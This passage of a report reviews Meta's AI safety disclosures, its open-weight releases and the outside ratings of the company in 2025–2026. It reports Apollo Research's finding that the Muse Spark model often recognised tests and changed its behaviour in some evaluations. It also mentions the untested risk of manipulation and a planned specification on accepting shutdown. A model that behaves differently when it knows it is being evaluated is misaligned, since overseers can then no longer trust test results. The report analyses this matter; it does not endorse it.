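In the later report, Meta still calls Llama 4 open source but makes no case for openness. It says more about the Frontier AI Framework, describing the two original risk areas and saying that it has processes to keep risks within acceptable levels, but it does not explain what happens at each level. It also does not mention in that subsection that it had replaced the framework four months earlier, or that its newest models were closed. The reporting year partly excuses the last two omissions, since both changes came in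 2026, but Meta refers to events of March 2026 elsewhere in the report.

### Open weights in 2026

In August 2026, Zuckerberg argued in *The Future is for Everyone* that concentrating superintelligence (AI beyond human ability) in a few institutions would itself be dangerous, and that safety depends on a balance of power. Meta made a similar case for Llama in the 2024 edition, but to widen access Zuckerberg now also plans for Meta to give billions of people free versions of its AI and sell extra computing power by auction. Unlike people who download a model's weights, users of a free service depend on Meta to keep running it and can't inspect or alter the model.

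Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes a tension in the plan, because personal superintelligence needs enormous data centres, which favour the largest companies and could produce an even more concentrated platform. The article also lists an AI safety governance system involving an independent board among the essay's proposals. Under version 2 of the framework, by contrast, Meta's own executives decide.

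For several months it was unclear whether Meta would publish its model weights. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the model. Constantin added that the European Union's AI Act does not extend its open-source exemption to the most advanced models, so publishing the weights would not free Meta from the stricter rules.

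On 12 October, Meta introduced its most capable models in *Muse Wonder* (2026) and offered them through its API. Three days later, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it released the weights of a version of Muse Spark. The model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The announcement's title implies that Muse Wonder remained closed, since Muse Wonder would otherwise be the most capable US open-weight model.

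Meta has kept part of the policy it praised in the 2024 edition. It still publishes powerful models, but no longer its best ones. Meta says the licence has limited commercial terms and lets "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some cannot.

The release is also a harder test of the framework than the closed launch in April. Some of the safeguards that reduced Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk to moderate, such as monitoring for persistent misuse, depend on Meta running the service, so they don't apply to downloaded weights. Meta says it gave the open version additional safety training for this reason. It also says the model met the release thresholds in the framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the policy's third name in under two years. Meta published detailed results in a model card on launch day, but anyone could download the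 model before the full evaluation report was out, which Meta said would be available soon.

### Outside auditors by the end of 2026

The latest commitment, which is voluntary, came from Washington. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. As of 5 December, that deadline had not passed.

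A safety team would not be wholly new for Meta, even after the 2023 break-up. Meta Superintelligence Labs has a preparedness, red teaming and alignment team, which co-wrote the Muse Spark report. An outside auditor could bring a larger change. Apollo tested a model, whereas an auditor could examine whether Meta follows its own rules, for instance whether the right executives saw the right results before approving a release. In 2023 Meta had that sort of independent check on its carbon figures but reported none for its AI pages. Much will depend on the standard the auditors apply, and the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired auditors.

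## How outsiders have assessed Meta

Several outside groups score AI companies on transparency or safety. The ones described here use model documentation, safety policies, news coverage and answers from the companies. They don't grade the Responsible Business Practices Report, but they provide a separate check on similar claims. Some measure only what a company discloses, while others try to judge what it does.

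### What Meta discloses about Llama

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, such as Llama, that others can build on. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities ask 100 questions about a developer's main model and award one point for each satisfactory answer. The questions cover the data and computing power behind the model, the model itself, and its use after release. A company can often earn a point by disclosing that it does nothing in the area asked about. For example, Meta would have earned the point on whistleblower protection by stating that it had no policy.

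Meta ranked first in 2023 among the six developers scored in every edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. By 2025 it ranked last of the six and ninth of the 13 companies scored that year. Its score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

Part of that fall comes from a harder test. The researchers rewrote the questions for 2025 and raised the standard for several, and the average score dropped 17 points. But Meta lost 29, and of the nine companies scored in both years, only the French developer Mistral lost more. Stanford CRFM's summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), notes that IBM and Writer raised their scores significantly under the new questions.

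Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives the result for each question, based on answers that Meta supplied about Llama 4. Meta earned 7 of 34 points on the resources used to build the model, 12 of 30 on the model itself and 12 of 36 on its use. The questions closest to the claims in Meta's reports went as follows:

| Question | What Meta disclosed | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks did it consider? | Weapons of mass destruction and explosives, child safety, cyberattacks | Yes |
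| What did its risk tests find? | A description of the review process, without precise results | No |
| Who outside Meta tested the model before release? | Nothing | No |
| Which safety measures did it apply in the later stages of training? | "A range of techniques", plus Llama Guard 4 | No |
| How well did those measures work? | Nothing | No |
| What level of risk would block a release? | The Frontier AI Framework | Yes |
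| In what stages did it release the model? | The licence terms | No |
| Which safety tools does it offer developers? | Llama Guard, Prompt Guard, CyberSecEval | Yes |
| How does it enforce its rules on use? | Nothing | No |
| Which body reviews the model before release? | Nothing | No |

Meta earned one of the five points on risks and none of the five on safety measures built into the model. It had updated its answer on those measures to include Llama Guard 4, but that is a separate model, so it isn't evidence of how safe Llama is without it. The scorers did not count it toward those measures and gave Meta credit for it under tools for developers instead.

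The scoring was strict in some places and lenient in others. Meta reported that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million hours of processor time, but earned no point for computing power because the index required the total number of calculations. Yet the scorers gave Meta a point for safeguards for business customers, even though it had left that answer blank, because they considered Llama Guard sufficient. A difference of a point or two between companies therefore means little, but a zero on every question about built-in safety measures is harder to explain by inconsistent scoring.

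### From F to D+ on safety

The AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their disclosures. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute's staff collect evidence and send companies a survey, and a panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0).

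For the Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers considered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators. Not every reviewer graded every area, and each could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across areas. Five of the nine companies, including Meta, answered the survey.

Meta's first-round grades come from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and its mid-2025 grades come from the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

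| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| Rank | 6th of 6 | 5th of 7 | 4th of 9 |
| Risk assessment | D+ | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D- | D- | D+ |
| Information sharing | F | D | D+ |

The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published between the last two rounds, again gave Meta a D, with a score of 1.10, and ranked it sixth of eight.

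Meta improved most in safety frameworks because it had none in December 2024 and published one two months later. Its lowest grade is for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers welcomed Meta's new interest in frontier risks but still gave the company an F. Five other companies also got an F, and the highest grade was a D+.

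Meta's grade for current harms is lower than in 2024. The grade combines scores on standard safety tests with a company's record of real incidents. One reviewer called Meta "notorious" for child safety problems and cited a $375 million jury finding and incidents involving sexualised companion chatbots. The institute added two indicators in 2026, on major incidents and military use, so the lower grade does not by itself show that Meta's products became more harmful.

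Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which is mainly about companies weakening their commitments, reported Meta's rise from sixth to fourth. The change in rank exaggerates Meta's progress. Meta would have come fourth even with its winter score, because xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, which had both been ahead of it, dropped below 0.9. It remains well behind Google DeepMind, which is third with 2.01.

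### A separate rating of the Frontier AI Framework

The risk-management nonprofit SaferAI has looked more closely at company safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

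Meta scored 21 per cent, fourth behind Anthropic (34), OpenAI (33) and the Emirati company G42 (24). The median was 18 per cent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Meta could have more than doubled its score, to 51 per cent, by matching the best existing practice on every criterion.

In the four parts of the assessment, Meta scored 23 per cent for identifying risks, 27 for analysing them, 20 for treating them and 15 for governance. It had the highest score of any company on risk modelling, 41 per cent, because of its published threat scenarios. Governance was the only part in which it fell clearly below the median, which was 20 per cent.

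Stelling and colleagues placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the AI Safety Index puts it far behind. The researchers attribute such differences to having read only the companies' frameworks, while other assessments also count safety research and model documentation. Meta's framework was more explicit than Google DeepMind's about threats and monitoring after release, but the company's wider record looked weaker than its framework.

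The rating applies to the 2025 version of the framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded Meta after it published version 2 in April 2026 and reached a similar view. They praised its "strong threat modeling" but judged its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate, and one noted Meta had backslid on its commitment to pause.

### Investors and AI principles

Some investors also want more detail about how companies govern AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks large companies on social and environmental issues, runs a coalition that presses technology companies on AI ethics. According to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), the coalition's members include 64 investors who together manage $11.3 trillion.

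When the coalition began in 2022, it asked companies only to publish AI principles. Its researchers track 200 technology companies, and the number with published principles rose from 33 in 2021 to 71 in September 2024. Meta was early, having published its five pillars in June 2021. But by 2024 the coalition was also asking for oversight of AI, an account of how principles shape particular products, and assessments of AI's effect on human rights.

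The industry has moved more slowly on these. The number of companies with a formal AI governance structure, such as an ethics committee, more than doubled in a year, from 19 to 41, but the World Benchmarking Alliance found little information about what these bodies do in practice. The share of published principles that mention human rights fell from 60 to 53 per cent, and few companies explained how they assess AI's effects on those rights. The alliance also found that the largest American cloud companies were especially reluctant to talk to investors.

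At Meta's 2024 annual meeting, shareholders proposed that the company report each year on the risks of misinformation that people create or spread with generative AI, its plans to reduce the harm, and how it would measure whether those plans worked. The board opposed the proposal and cited the five pillars. The pillars describe Meta's aims, so citing them didn't meet the request for measurements.

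The proposal failed, as any proposal will if Mark Zuckerberg votes against it. Meta's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg holds most of the Class B shares, which give him a majority of the votes. If insiders held 60 per cent of the votes and all opposed a proposal, it would officially receive only 20 per cent support even if half of the remaining votes were in favour. Campaigners therefore also calculate the result without insiders' shares to measure support among other investors, though this result has no legal force.

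### Four claims and the evidence for them

**Principles guide Meta's AI work.** Meta has published its principles and, in the 2023 edition, gave examples of work on fairness. To confirm that the principles guide the work, outsiders would need to see how Meta turns them into rules for a particular model and whether the model follows those rules. Stanford CRFM gave Meta a point for describing the tone it wanted from Llama 4, including less moralising and fewer needless refusals, but withheld the point for stating which behaviour it permits and prohibits. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute found no published specification of how Meta's models should behave.

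The specification that Meta promised in version 2 of its framework would fill this gap. It would cover honesty, refusals and whether a model accepts being shut down. Meta says it will test its models against the specification and publish the results. If it does, outsiders will be able to compare a stated principle with a model's measured behaviour, which they could not do with the five pillars.

**Meta says it releases Llama responsibly.** In its account of the 2024 edition, Meta supported this claim with a download count and the membership of the AI Alliance. The transparency index found better evidence elsewhere, and gave Meta points for publishing a licence, a list of prohibited uses and a guide for developers. Meta also runs a "bug bounty", which pays outsiders who report faults, including faults in Meta AI.

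But these documents mostly cover how other people should behave. Meta disclosed much less about its own part in the release of Llama 4. It wrote that the model did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but gave Stanford CRFM no figures that would let a reader judge that conclusion. It also named no outside tester and didn't explain how it detects or punishes prohibited uses. The available evidence supports the narrower claim that Meta released Llama with rules and guidance.

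The claim that safeguards are in place has the most support, and that support has grown. On the web page for the 2025 edition, Meta names security tools that anyone can download. Its 2026 model reports also rate a model's risk before and after safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) says the model reached the high-risk level before safeguards and "moderate or lower" afterwards. The Llama 4 documentation included no such comparison.

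Both ratings are Meta's own, however. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers acknowledged that Meta had done more internal and external testing, but raised its risk assessment grade only from D to D+ between mid-2025 and mid-2026. They noted that Meta had not tested whether its model could manipulate people. They also criticised the whole industry for the lack of independent review; a company that hires an outside tester can still decide what the tester sees and may publish.

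Apollo Research's finding that Muse Spark often recognised tests shows why outside testing is useful, since a company would have little reason to publicise such a weakness. As a partial explanation, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that the evaluations in which this awareness changed the model's behaviour may have been easier to recognise because they mainly came from outside Meta and used publicly available material.

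In its Responsible Business Practices Reports, Meta presents its AI governance as accountable, with a chain of responsibility that leads up to a board committee. Outside assessments are least favourable on this claim. Meta did not answer the transparency index's question about an oversight body, although in answer to another question it mentioned the "leadership team" that approves releases. SaferAI gave Meta 15 per cent for governance. Even after version 2 of Meta's framework named the executives in charge, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute objected that the board had no stated power over decisions to release a model. In the framework, Meta says only that the board oversees "product and regulatory compliance".

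Whistleblowing is another weak point. Meta promises to protect employees who use its planned reporting protocol from retaliation, but every report would go to its internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. The last two decide whether to release models, so an employee who thought either of them had broken the rules would be sending the report to that same person. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company, and for other cases of suppressing dissent.

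### How far to trust the scores

All these assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to make public. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework contains a commitment but do not judge its quality. They say their method can underrate a careful company that writes little down and overrate a careless one that makes detailed promises.

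In December 2025 Meta scored zero on the transparency index's question about whistleblowing policy because it disclosed nothing. The reviewers who called the policy reasonable seven months later had more information, including Meta's survey answers. A zero for nondisclosure is a fair mark for transparency but poor evidence about what happens inside the company.

The scores also reflect what the assessors value. The AI Safety Index scores companies partly on whether they have endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. Meta's stated goal is to give everyone a personal superintelligence, so it loses credit here for disagreeing with the index's premise. SaferAI's comparison with nuclear power is also demanding, since that industry has had decades to develop its methods.

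Open release is harder to score fairly. Meta's main reply to doubts about its transparency, repeated in version 2 of the framework, is that outsiders can examine an open model for themselves. Downloaded weights don't reveal what data Meta used or what its safety tests found, however. The transparency index partly accepts Meta's argument. It gave Meta a point for releasing Llama 4's weights and others for things that follow from the release, such as letting users see all of the model's output. It gave no point for the model's running speed, which Meta had said any developer could measure. On average, the five companies with open models outscored the eight with closed ones in every part of the index, so openness is not a handicap there.

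The AI Safety Index is less favourable to open models. One of its criteria is whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once they have a copy. It does give some credit for helping outside safety researchers, including by giving them access to models. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, and *Life After Llama* called the change a significant loss for developers. The index's reviewers raised Meta's overall safety grade in the next round for other reasons, but the result shows that a company can become less open and still score better on safety. The reviewers finished collecting evidence four months before Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, so no round of the index has yet covered that decision.
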